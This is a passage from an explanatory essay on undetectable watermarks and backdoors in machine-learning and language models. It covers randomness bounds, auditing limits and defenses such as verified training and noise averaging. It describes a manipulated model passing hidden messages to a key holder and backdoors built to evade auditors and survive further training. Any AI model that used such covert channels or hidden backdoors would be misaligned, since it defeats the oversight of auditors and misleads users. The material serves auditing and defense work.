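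For a text of length L, their method needs randomness on the order of λ√L, where λ sets the level of security. If a text becomes four times as long, its randomness grows about fourfold, but the amount the method needs only doubles. The method can therefore mark answers of ordinary variety if they are long enough, but not short or predictable ones. Christ and colleagues proved that every undetectable watermark has some limit of this kind. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) also requires some randomness for watermarks that must be undetectable and survive attempts to remove them.

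A watermark can thus affect nearly every long answer without changing anything an outsider could feasibly measure, so premise 2 isn't true of every broad manipulation. But the watermark can't also make the model noticeably favor a brand or a political party. Christ and colleagues note that the marked model's answers must be identical in quality to the unmarked model's, because any difference would let an observer tell the models apart.

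A guarantee of undetectability has to cover many outputs together. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, describes a watermark that makes an image model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. No single picture looks wrong, but the problem is obvious across a collection. Some practical watermarks guarantee only that each output looks normal by itself. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme and a theoretical one, and formally proves undetectability only for the theoretical one.

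Some effects matter even though only the key holder can observe them. *SoK* also describes watermarks that carry a message. In principle, a manipulated model could use such a watermark to pass private information to the key holder inside answers that look ordinary to everyone else. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it limits only effects the auditor can observe.

Knowing the secret can make detection easy. If a developer publishes a watermark's key, anyone can find the signal in texts that previously looked normal. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove ownership of a network by revealing its backdoor, which anyone could then confirm by running the network on two inputs.

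### From the derivation to an audit

The derivation compares two distributions of models, but the bank has only one model to examine. Suppose a test flags 50 percent of honest networks and 51 percent of altered ones. If the test flags the bank's network, the bank learns almost nothing about whether it was altered. By Miller's formula, an auditor would need about 39,000 networks from each procedure to detect the difference reliably, so the difference may be undetectable in practice.

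The auditor also has to know how a normal model would behave. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a 2021 result by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how a malicious trainer could make a model that gets every training example right and everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from an accurate model. A manipulation could hardly have a broader effect, but it can stay hidden only from an auditor who lacks new examples with known correct answers, since a few of those would expose it.

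The derivation also doesn't identify the right test. If a manipulation makes models recommend one brand much more often, counting recommendations of that brand will reveal it, but the auditor has to think of counting them. It may take an expert to recognize subtly bad medical advice, and the effects of bad investment advice may take years to appear.

### Defenses that don't require detection

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent it or limit its effects. In the random-feature case, the bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues caution that such proofs take the company considerably more work than the training itself. They add that this approach is much harder to use if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

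The bank could also make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers. This can neutralize a backdoor that depends on very small changes to the input. But the noise has to be larger than those changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. A company that knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to need larger changes.

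Further training is a less dependable remedy, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a manipulator can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard further training no longer changes its weights. Watermarks are easier to remove in theory. Christ and colleagues proved that a user with sufficiently detailed access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark with a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.
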